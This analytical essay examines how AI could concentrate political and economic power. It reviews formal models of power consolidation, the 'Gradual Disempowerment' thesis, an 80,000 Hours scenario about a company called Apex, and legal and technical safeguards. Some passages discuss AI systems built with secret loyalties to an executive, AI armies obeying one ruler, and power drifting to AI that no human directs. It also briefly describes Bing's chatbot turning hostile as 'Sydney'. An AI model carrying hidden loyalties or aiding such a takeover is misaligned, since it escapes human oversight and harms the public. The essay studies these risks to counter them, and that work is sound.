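Each link in the model always helps or always harms. In *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2024) work out where the help or harm might come from. They model a society of elites and ordinary citizens in which institutions and culture each affect how the other changes. Institutions are how much weight each group's wishes have in government decisions, and culture is how values are spread within the groups.

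They compare the total effect of an institutional reform with the effect it would have had if culture had stayed the same. The change in culture adds to the reform's effect when culture and institutions are complements, and reduces it when they are substitutes. If a reform would have raised output by 10 with culture unchanged, the total might be 15 with complements and 6 with substitutes (these numbers are also invented).

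In their first example, the elite consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live by taxing workers, and a bourgeoisie, who are richer than the workers but share their values. If the bourgeoisie dominate the elite, they may give workers some control over taxes. Taxes will then stay low, so the workers work harder. Because aristocrats can then extract less, they have less reason to raise their children as aristocrats, and as their numbers fall, the elite becomes more willing to share control. A society that starts with too many aristocrats may never begin this process and can stay stuck with high taxes and low output.

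In the second example, the elite are corrupt officials, and some citizens have civic capital, meaning habits and values that make public services work better. Civic capital spreads more easily when citizens are well represented. But as it spreads, there is less corruption to control and a weaker case for giving citizens more formal power, so democratic reform partly undermines itself.

Bisin and Verdier also prove two general results that fit the three-pathway model. First, their society settles near a steady state only if the complementarity isn't too strong, just as the three advantages fade only if the links are weaker than 0.10. Second, it can swing back and forth on its way there only if culture and institutions are substitutes. Similarly, the three-pathway model produces swings if, for example, wealth pays for soldiers but soldiers drive away wealth.

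Their paper is not evidence about media capture or chatbots, because it deals with values rather than information and its two examples are stylised societies, not estimates from data. It does show that the same kind of link can amplify a change in one society and dampen it in another, and that lesson carries over to the pathways. A rich man's newspaper might help a government whose favours he needs and hurt one that has threatened to tax him. They also point out that when the multipliers are large, it matters less whether culture or institutions moved first. Something similar is probably true of the pathways. If wealth and force grew together, there may be no good answer to which of them "caused" a dictatorship.

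### How rivals drop out

The economist Freddie Papazyan is more interested in competition. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models a society of several families or groups who repeatedly fight over a prize such as public funds or favourable laws. Each holds a stock of power, which could be money for lobbying, connections or weapons. Power wears away unless its owner pays to maintain it, and building it quickly costs disproportionately more than building it slowly. If player i has power xᵢ, its chance of winning is

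pᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + e^(λx₂) + … + e^(λx_N)),

where N is the number of players and λ measures how much power counts compared with luck. From this formula, a little extra power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate λp(1 − p). The rate is highest when p is one half, so power is most worth having in a close fight between two.

Say λ is 4. With two equal players, the rate is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If one player has power 1 and the other has none, the weaker player wins less than 2% of the time, and the rate is only 0.07. The weaker player may well decide that catching up isn't worth the effort. The leader may then settle for less power than it would have needed against an equal.

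With three players, the outcome depends on how much power each starts with. If all three start close together, they push one another up until each holds the most power the model allows. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up and let their power decline. If two start close together and ahead of the third, those two push each other up and the third drops out, leaving an oligarchy of two. A shock can move a society from one of these paths to another, but the further the society has gone along its path, the bigger the shock must be.

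Papazyan's main result is that equality among the powerful always breaks down eventually as the number of players grows, so only dictatorships and small enough oligarchies remain stable. When N equal players compete, each wins with probability 1/N, and the rate is λ(N − 1)/N². With λ still at 4, this is 0.36 for ten players, 0.31 for twelve and 0.28 for thirteen. If the last unit of power takes 0.30 to maintain, twelve equal players will all keep theirs, but thirteen won't, because each faces so many strong opponents that a little more power helps too little to be worth maintaining. The sociologist Robert Michels claimed in 1911 that this breakdown happens in every large organisation and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

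Unlike the three-pathway model, Papazyan's model doesn't require the leader to have advantages that multiply. The results are the same whether or not existing power makes further power easier to gain, because what matters is that the others stop competing. So power could still become concentrated even if every loop in a society had a factor below 1. A group whose advantages were slowly fading could be left without competitors if its rivals' advantages faded faster.

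Papazyan has become slightly more cautious about the result. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024), he wrote that power "inevitably" falls into a few hands when nothing checks the competition. In the abstract he presented at a conference in July, Papazyan (2026) changed the word to "generically".

The caution is sensible because the result depends on several assumptions. First, the players can't form coalitions, though people with little individual power have usually resisted the powerful through unions, parties and alliances. Second, the prize stays the same size however many players there are. If it grows fast enough with their number, equality can survive in a large society. Third, there is only one kind of power, so the model can't describe conversion between wealth, force and information. Fourth, the players don't look far ahead. When they are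 extremely patient, the only stable outcome is for everyone to have full power, because a one-time sacrifice then brings a permanent benefit.

Foresight has a different effect in the first essay of *Dynamic Models of Endogenous Political Power*, a theoretical collection in which players bargain instead of fighting. Far-sighted players never slide into dictatorship unless they start in one, but they don't reach equality either. Two of them end up splitting everything equally between themselves, and those two stay in place permanently. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elites who outspend democratic reforms gives yet another result. The models are all mathematically sound, but their results differ because they make different assumptions about what people compete over, how they compete, and how far ahead they plan. No single model is therefore enough to predict where a real society will end up.

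### Could it happen without anyone seeking power?

In each of these models, somebody wants more power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anyone seeking it. In their account, the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. More importantly, all three have needed people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas, so they could not stray too far from what people need. If AI systems did these things instead, all three could drift away from human interests together, even if everyone involved was only making ordinary decisions.

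A firm that kept humans in charge of its investments would lose customers to one that didn't. Governments would fear falling behind their neighbours if they kept humans in their armies and offices. Individuals would turn to AI companions because they are patient and always available. None of this would require anyone to plot against others.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the three systems will correct one another, as happens when a government regulates a harmful industry. First, one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Second, using one system to fix another can shift the burden instead of removing it. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI companies, they have an income again, but they now depend on the state, which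 no longer depends on them. Third, the incentive to replace people is present in all three systems, so the healthy ones will be under the same pressure as the one they are supposed to correct.

They also suggest that the early stages could be pleasant. In one simplified projection, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Voters who judged by their pay would see no reason to object until late in the process.

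Their best real example of an unplanned loop is small. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became part of the training data for new models. Later models from other companies could slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But the example also suggests that such loops can be interrupted, because companies noticed the problem and now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

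*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a broader problem than extreme power concentration. Power could pass to AI systems that no human directs, so that even the richest people lost control. A small group might still end up dominant if it owned or controlled those systems. In terms of the three-pathway model, the paper explains why the links might strengthen and the 20% losses shrink without any group working toward that. The resulting loop would then benefit whoever was ahead at the time, even though they hadn't built it.

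The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that this kind of story leaves out most of what societies do. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He mainly objects that all the feedback in these accounts makes matters worse. In them, people lose their jobs, their influence and their culture without forming movements, splitting into camps or changing their minds about the technology.

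Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. He prefers the military historian Alex Roland's image, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People also react to what they think is coming. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval well before the AI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

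Much of this criticism is justified. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", but they can't know that without estimating how strongly people would resist. In the three-pathway model, even a small harm of 0.03 between two of the pathways was enough to end the growth. A theory that includes only reinforcing links can't show how much resistance it would take to stop the process.

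But Jedlička's criticism is less damaging to the links themselves. He accepts that looking at the economy, politics and culture together was an advance. He doesn't dispute that governments have treated people better when they needed those people, and nothing in his argument makes that need less important. It is also not quite fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition, since they discuss attempts to use the state or culture as a brake and argue that these may backfire. He could reply that they chose examples in which such attempts do backfire.

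Conflict can also increase the concentration of power. Jedlička's own historical example is the growth of the American military-industrial complex, in which the success of the Manhattan Project led to lasting government spending on science with military uses. Fear of a foreign rival or of disorder at home has long been a reason for giving a few people more power. A public that reacts only after strikes have lost their force will also have less to bargain with. The critique shows that the drift toward concentration could stop, but whether it does depends on the strength and timing of the reaction.

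### The Apex scenario, link by link

In the invented story about Apex AI from 80,000 Hours, the people at the top do seek power, but mostly by nudging decisions that other people make. Divided into steps, the story contains all six links between the pathways:

| Step | Link |
|---|---|
| Apex is first to automate AI research and uses its lead to get three of nine seats on the council that controls American AI | economic lead to political power |
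| It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers | political power to information |
| By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base | political power to wealth |
| The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox AI, but the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal dies | information to wealth |
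| The merged company would have 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems, and most people's AI advisers are Apex or Paradox models | wealth to information |
| By 2035 the two companies' systems write most of the council's proposals and decide what its other members get to read | information to political power |

The first step is fairly plausible. A government that feared China might well put its AI companies under one body, and the company with the best technology would be well placed to ask for seats on it. In the story, China's laboratories are only months behind, which makes the fear reasonable.

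The same detail makes the ending hard to believe. Chinese laboratories begin their own rapid improvement in 2029, yet by 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. If the tripling took the six years from 2029, the American economy grew about 20% a year. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain why China, with nearly the same AI and a larger industrial base, would not also grow. This is the weakest step in the scenario. If China grew too, Apex's executives would dominate one country and face a well-armed rival in another.

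The next weakest link is the council's dependence on a single supplier. Apex has three seats, and the government and other companies have the other six. Yet all of the council's AI systems run on Apex's architecture and quietly favour Apex in ways that weaker models can't detect. Competing laboratories would have strong reasons to look for this bias, and their models should not be much weaker, since they were only months behind at the start. Even after the merger, others would control 40% of the computing power. The story therefore works only if Apex has pulled far ahead of everyone by 2032, or if the council has stopped the others from inspecting anything on grounds of secrecy. Both are possible, but they are substantial assumptions.

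It is also odd that the president gives up so easily. Presidents often ignore economic forecasts, and this one would know that the forecast came from a body on which Apex sits. The retreat is more believable because the public is already persuaded. When people ask their AI advisers about the merger, the advisers argue that it serves the national interest, and most people want to beat China anyway. The experiments on persuasion make some influence of this kind likely, but they don't show that it would settle a national argument in which other companies and politicians were making the opposite case.

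Existing evidence better supports the merger step. *Political Power and Market Power* (Valletti, 2025) reports a study by Valletti, Bo Cowgill and Andrea Prat of two decades of American mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions. They found that companies often spend more on politics after merging, and that the increase lasts. A merged Apex would therefore probably have tried harder to influence the government. But the study doesn't show that the extra spending bought the companies anything, such as permission for the next merger.

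A story with six uncertain steps is unlikely to come true as written. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance. This is not an estimate of how likely extreme concentration is in general, because power could concentrate in many other ways. 80,000 Hours calls the story "very stylised" and presents it as only one possibility. Some steps also matter more than others. Apex could lose a council seat or some of its tax revenue and carry on much as before, but the merger removes the competitor best placed to expose what Apex is doing. If the president had blocked it, Paradox could still have examined Apex's systems and would still have had a commercial reason to publish what it found.

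## What works against concentration?

Several forces weaken the links between the pathways, including the competition that Apex's merger removed. Some work only because rulers and companies still need people's labour or consent, so AI could weaken these forces just when people need them most.

### Would the powerful stop it themselves?

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why the enormous majority of people who don't want extreme concentration of power wouldn't win. The general public would lose power, as would most people who are rich and influential today and everyone at the AI companies that aren't in the lead. Democracies also have old institutions meant to prevent such concentration.

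Hadshar's first reply is that change may come too fast. Laws and norms developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed, and a huge AI workforce might get around them before anyone could respond. This applies mostly to sudden power grabs after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Her second reply, which covers slower cases, is that epistemic interference may leave people too confused to notice what is happening. Voters may also care more about other things, such as larger handouts or rights for the AI systems some of them are dating.

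Qureshi was still puzzled about the very rich, who would keep their influence longer than ordinary workers and could fund a campaign against the leader. Hadshar thinks the leader might buy them off. If returns to capital rise enormously, its owners will become much richer, and many may accept a loss of political power in exchange.

A made-up example shows why a shared interest in stopping a leader might not be enough to make people resist. Ten magnates have 10 each, and at least six must resist together to stop the leader. The leader offers 5 to anyone who doesn't resist. A magnate who accepts has 15 whatever the others do, while one who resists has 10 if enough others join and may lose everything if they don't. Each therefore does better by accepting, although nothing obliges the leader to let them keep the money. Russia's businessmen faced a similar choice in 2000, when Putin reportedly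 told them they could keep their fortunes if they stayed out of politics. Most did, and they were mostly quiet when the state arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003.

Neither of Hadshar's replies shows that resistance would fail. She accepts that people "will fight tooth and nail" if the danger is easy to see and nothing else seems more pressing. Her second reply assumes that people have already lost much of their epistemic capacity, so it explains how the epistemic route could remove resistance to the other routes, but not why that resistance would be weak to begin with. Resistance by the rich has one advantage over a strike because it depends on property instead of labour, but they would have to act while courts and police still protected that property.

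### What repression costs the ruler

Repressive governments tend to make their countries poorer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues estimate that a country that becomes democratic has about 20% more income per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have had. They find signs that democracies invest more, educate more children and suffer less unrest. A dictator gives up some of this income and so has less money for police and soldiers.

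Automation would remove part of this economic loss. Schooling matters less to output if machines do the work, and unrest does less damage if there are no workers to strike. Hadshar points out that a government that cancelled an election today would harm its own economy, but that this might stop being true. Fear of confiscation would still deter private investors, but that would matter to the ruler only as long as he or she needed them.

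Dictators also have trouble finding out what is going on. In *The Dictator Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2023) draws on the economist Ronald Wintrobe's idea that a dictator never knows the true state of his country because the information that reaches him is always distorted. Officials who fear him have good reason to report success. In 2022, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time brightness and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. Some of this exaggeration is probably meant to fool foreigners, so the estimate doesn't measure exactly how badly informed the rulers are.

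*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. The paper's examples of such mistakes include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. But a ruler can stay in power after a disastrous decision, as Mao did after the Great Leap Forward.

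AI could make it easier for rulers to get honest reports from officials. Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents and costs less than older kinds of surveillance. A program that estimates harvests from satellite pictures has no motive to falsify them, as an official afraid of losing his job does. Such a program might have shown Mao that his officials' figures were false. But engineers have to build and maintain the program, and if the ruler punishes them for unwelcome results, they will learn to adjust it until it produces welcome ones.

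Citizens also hide their views from the government, and AI may make this harder for the government to deal with. A censorship system learns from examples of what people write. The more a government punishes criticism, the less of it people post, and the fewer examples the system has to learn from. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people switch to puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the banned ones, which the system hasn't seen before.

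Yang tested this with Chinese data and found that AI censorship became less accurate where there had been more repression beforehand, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). This is better evidence than most of the debate offers. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could feed autocrats' illusions about the world. In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell admits that their argument was sweeping, while Yang tested specific hypotheses.

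The same distortion could affect the AI that advises a ruler. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained simple language models on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Wikipedia. The models associated very different adjectives with democracy, equality and figures from Chinese history. A government can avoid some of this distortion by using text from abroad. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang notes that data from democracies is useful for the AI that autocracies use for repression.

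Even a well-trained system makes errors when it looks for something rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are organising against the government. A system that catches 90 of them might also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. If officials adjust it to flag only 0.1% of innocent people, that number falls to about 1,000, but the system might catch only 60 organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that the false accusations create grievances and teach people that obedience won't keep them safe, while the missed organisers give the government a false sense of stability.

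So AI probably eases the ruler's problem with officials more than the one with citizens. But misjudging citizens is dangerous mainly because they can strike, desert or rebel. If they could do none of these things, being wrong about what they thought would not endanger him, though mistakes about foreign rivals might still ruin him. He would also have to worry about the AI itself, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people may hesitate to use AI to seek power if they fear that it could turn on them.

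### Can competitors keep up?

Competition between AI developers restrains each of them, and open-weight models extend that competition to people who couldn't develop AI themselves. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best models on average. The gap now looks substantial. On an index by Artificial Analysis that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September 2026, while the best open model that month, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 according to Xiaomi. Points on this index don't convert directly into months.

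A three-month lag could also matter far more in future. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lag is now a gap of about 3.5 points. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 14 points.

Several companies are still competing to build the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. Google, Meta and xAI also train advanced models, and at least four Chinese companies publish competitive open models. But these comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them.

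An institution can also have a good model but lack the computing power to use it widely. Suppose each running copy of an open model needs eight chips. A university with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. If the task is to read every document a regulator has published, or to look for flaws in every bank's software, the university is far behind even though its model is just as good.

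80,000 Hours suggests that open competition might grow if developers gained less from expensive training and more from using extra computing power each time a model answers. More companies could then afford to build a good model, but the richest users would still get the best results because they could pay for more computing power per answer. The number of companies near the frontier could therefore increase without much benefit to everyone else.

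Competition also does not prevent some kinds of concentration. Hadshar notes that several companies could be evenly matched while a small group of their executives still made most of the important decisions. They could also all sell AI to a head of state who wanted systems loyal to him personally. Similarly, competing persuaders may undo one another's influence without leaving the public better informed.

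Foreign rivals have sometimes ended tyrannies that citizens could not end themselves. Hadshar's examples are Nazi Germany, which other powers conquered, and the Soviet Union, which competed visibly with countries that were run differently and eventually did better. This check would survive the automation of work, because a foreign army doesn't need the consent of the people it liberates. It would disappear if one government dominated the world. It might also disappear if several governments divided the world and used AI to enforce the agreement permanently, though Hadshar is unsure whether this is technically possible.

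### When state and society grow strong together

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) describes a contest between the elite and society that can make both sides stronger, whereas each force discussed so far works by making someone weaker. The elite builds up the state's capacity, for example to tax, run offices and enforce laws. Society builds up its capacity to organise, through associations, protests and political participation. Both kinds of capacity are useful in themselves, and each side also uses its own to resist the other.

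The model measures society's capacity, x, and the state's, s, from 0 to 1. The elite wins a conflict if s ≥ x + σ, where σ is luck. As in Papazyan's model, capacity wears away without investment, and a little more of it is worth most when the sides are nearly equal. Below a certain threshold, capacity is also harder to build, as a tax office is when a country has no trained staff or records. Society grows stronger when

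h(x − s) > c + max(γ − x, 0),

where h(x − s) is the benefit of a little more capacity, c the cost of replacing what wears away, and γ the threshold. The state follows the same rule with s in place of x on the right-hand side.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the benefit is 1 minus the gap between the two sides, c is 0.4 and γ is 0.5.

| Society at the start | State at the start | Where they end up |
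|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | both at 1, an "inclusive" state |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | society at 0, state at 0.6, a "despotic" state |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | society at 0.6, state at 0, a "weak" state |

In the first row, the gap is 0.2, so the benefit is 0.8. That exceeds both society's cost of 0.5 and the state's cost of 0.4, so both keep investing. In the second row, the benefit is only 0.6, which is less than society's cost of 0.7, so society stops investing. The state then has less reason to invest and settles at 0.6, well below the 1 it reaches against a strong society.

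The same shock can have opposite effects in different countries. If new technology adds 0.4 to the state in the third row, the state catches up with society and both rise to 1. The same increase in the first row makes the gap between state and society too large, and the country turns despotic. Police AI might therefore help a government that can barely enforce its laws become an effective democracy, but help a stronger government become a dictatorship.

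Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. An earlier version, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), traces Prussia's despotism to a militarised state and unusually harsh feudalism. Swiss peasants were freer, and cities such as Bern and Zürich could stand up to the nobility. Montenegro's clans were so strong that its ruling bishop couldn't stop their blood feuds. The examples fit well, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose them, and the model simplifies a lot by treating the elite and society as one player each.

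Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to place more countries on the same map by having four language models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade. Most countries ended up where the theory puts them. Zambia, which Songhori expected to have a weak state, came out balanced. Chile moved sharply towards state dominance with the coup of 1973 and back towards balance after 1990, which suggests that countries can sometimes escape despotism. But the models were presumably trained on text about the theory, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. Songhori also compared the scores with an index compiled by human experts, but says that agreement with the index does not prove the scores are accurate. In most countries, there was almost no agreement between the scores and the index on how state power changed from one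 decade to the next.

It is doubtful that the balance would survive automation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments may stay responsive more because they depend on citizens than because of elections. In the example above, if losing the power to strike cut society's capacity from 1 to 0.5, society would still find it worthwhile to rebuild. If its capacity fell to 0.4, it would give up. Both cases assume that organising costs no more than before. If automation permanently raised society's cost of upkeep above 1, organising would never be worth it, and no starting point would lead to balance. But AI might instead lower that cost, for example by making it easier to find out what large numbers of people want. The outcome depends partly on this cost, and the model doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall.

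### Which legal checks have force?

The strongest legal check on AI companies in late 2026 is the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of them. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't stop a European head of state from building a personally loyal army.

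American states have passed weaker laws. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who report dangers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005%. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so either law could be weakened.

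These laws focus on catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. They might reveal an attempt to concentrate power, but they don't prohibit one. Their whistleblower protections also depend on there being employees, and AI systems that replaced those employees might have no way to report wrongdoing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents and can sue them, but an investigation doesn't by itself change what they may do. The FTC is also a poor check on the president, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

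The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but secretly didn't might still face an FTC case for deceiving customers, but one that openly withdrew would probably face only bad publicity.

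The table compares these checks with the other forces, including the reluctance of soldiers that helped to defeat martial law in South Korea.

| Force | Link it weakens | Does it depend on human labour or consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Elites who would lose power | wealth to political power | on their consent, which the leader may be able to buy |
| Reluctant soldiers and officials | political power to wealth and information | on both |
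| Damage to growth from repression | political power to wealth | largely on labour |
| Officials' false reports | political power to information | on labour; AI could replace the officials |
| Citizens' silence and coded language | political power to information | on neither, but it matters less if citizens can't resist |
| Rival AI companies and open models | wealth to information and political power | on neither, but they need computing power |
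| Rival countries | political power to wealth and information | on neither, if their armies are automated |
| Organised society | all six links | on both, unless AI makes organising much cheaper |
| EU and state laws | wealth to information and political power | on voters' consent and a government willing to enforce them |
| FTC investigation | wealth to political power | on the consent of the president's appointees |
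| White House accord | wealth to information and political power | on the companies' own consent |

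## Which pathway should be countered first?

Most existing checks on power depend on people's labour or consent, so researchers have proposed new ones designed for AI. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on them, and in September 2025 the only public grant programme it could find was worth $4 million. With so little effort available, it matters which pathway people counter first, and they disagree about that.

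### Power grabs, information or money?

Tom Davidson treats power grabs as the central concern. In Forethought's study of coups, he and his co-authors argue that a successful coup would be unusually bad because its leader could then replace even his closest allies with AI systems that pursue his goals indefinitely. They also think safeguards that build on existing practice could make the risk of a coup very low, provided work on them starts now.

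Another argument for this order is that rule by one person is much worse than rule by several. A single dictator might have odd values and never question them, while a larger group would probably include someone who questioned them. Hadshar mentions this argument in *New 80k problem profile* without endorsing it. If it is right, power grabs matter most, since one person could hardly take sole control any other way.

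Hadshar is very uncertain, but told 80,000 Hours that she would choose epistemic capacity if she had to pick one area. People who understand what is happening can resist both coups and the power of wealth, and they will cope better with many other problems that AI causes. She also expects power grabs to come late. Plans to protect today's American government from a coup might be useless if the eventual power grab comes from some new organisation of people and AI systems. By then, a lot of AI labour will be available to help with solutions, whereas only people can work on the problems that come first.

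This argument about timing is weaker for secret loyalties. Later AI systems could inherit them, so a coup in 2035 might depend on a loyalty that an executive built into a model in 2028. The last good chance to prevent the coup would then come years before machines replaced any soldiers.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from economic incentives. If they are right that AI revenue removes a government's reasons to invest in its people, every other safeguard will depend on rulers who no longer need to keep it. Others start from Mann's four sources of power and would defend political institutions first, because money, force and ideas all tend to turn into political power and the state can also spread power out again. That is a good reason to protect legislatures and courts, but Mann thought no source was primary, and in Fujimori's Peru television was a stronger check than the courts.

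People disagree partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army and take over the world only if its AI improved extremely quickly, but that a head of state could acquire personally loyal military AI at almost any pace of improvement. Most of the economic routes would come later, after a more gradual period. Those who worry mainly about power grabs also disagree about whether a company's chief executive or a head of state is more likely to seize power. This matters because a safeguard against one may help the other.

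### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that current practice continues, and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

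"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
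| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Experts also cited economies of scale in computing and feedback between commercial and political power. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards built into AI models cannot fix such problems, which fall under competition policy, labour law and similar fields.

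The 18% covers outcomes much milder than extreme power concentration, so it is not an estimate of how likely that is. The survey defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in "certain entities or groups", which would include a few companies becoming much richer, and a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than permanent rule by a few. The panel may also overestimate these risks, because some experts put themselves forward and each rated only risks in their own field. In earlier forecasting studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. The experts also disagreed widely, especially about risks with no historical precedent.

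The study doesn't show which pathway to counter first either. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, nearly equal shares included power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, which is what Davidson and Hadshar mostly disagree about.

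### What reinforcement means for the choice

Suppose a company's money buys news outlets, their friendly coverage wins it influence over the government, and that influence brings contracts that make it richer. If the company needs every step, blocking any one of them will stop the loop, so reformers can choose the one that is easiest to block. But a ruler whose machines would put down any resistance doesn't need newspapers or contracts, so protecting them would do little to stop him.

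The case in between is harder, because the pathways may be linked in so many ways that removing one link doesn't stop the loop. In the earlier numerical model, with all six links equally strong, a group's advantage grew by 10% per period. Removing one link would slow that growth to about 4%, while weakening all six by slightly more than a third would stop it. This supports Hadshar's preference for broad measures, even if each is fairly weak.

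The fact that the pathways reinforce one another doesn't show that information should come first. Cutting both links from information to the other pathways would stop the growth in power, but so would cutting both links from wealth or both from force. The case for starting with information must therefore depend on its being easier to protect, or on people losing it earlier. A coup might also one day succeed without help from the other pathways, so some effort should go into measures that block one directly, particularly those that will be hard to add later.

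### What each safeguard would block

Hadshar thinks existing antitrust work and journalism help, but they don't constrain AI systems themselves. Most of the proposals below constrain either the systems or who can use them.

Transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, may be the broadest countermeasure. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls it a good candidate for helping against every pathway. Suppose a laboratory had to disclose that a third of its computing power last quarter went to a project only two executives could see. Legislators could ask what the project was for, and competitors and journalists would investigate. This would make it harder for insiders to use wealth and political power to gain an information advantage, and to use that advantage to gain more of both.

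Where some of these details could endanger national security or give away trade secrets, Forethought would publish a redacted version and show the full version to employees, officials, auditors and legislators from all major parties. False reports could make the measure fail, so auditors would need enough access to check them. The measure would also fail if the people who learned of the danger had no power to act.

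Training AI systems to follow the law, which Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed, would block some power grabs directly. An army of such systems would refuse an illegal order to arrest legislators. This training would also weaken the links from political power to wealth and information, since officials couldn't use the systems to unlawfully seize a company or spy on journalists. But a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, and some dangerous acts may not be illegal, perhaps including building a secret loyalty into an AI system.

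Somebody also has to decide what an unclear law means. Forethought considers three ways of doing this, and each gives someone an opening:

- The AI follows what the authors of its rules intended. The authors could then have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
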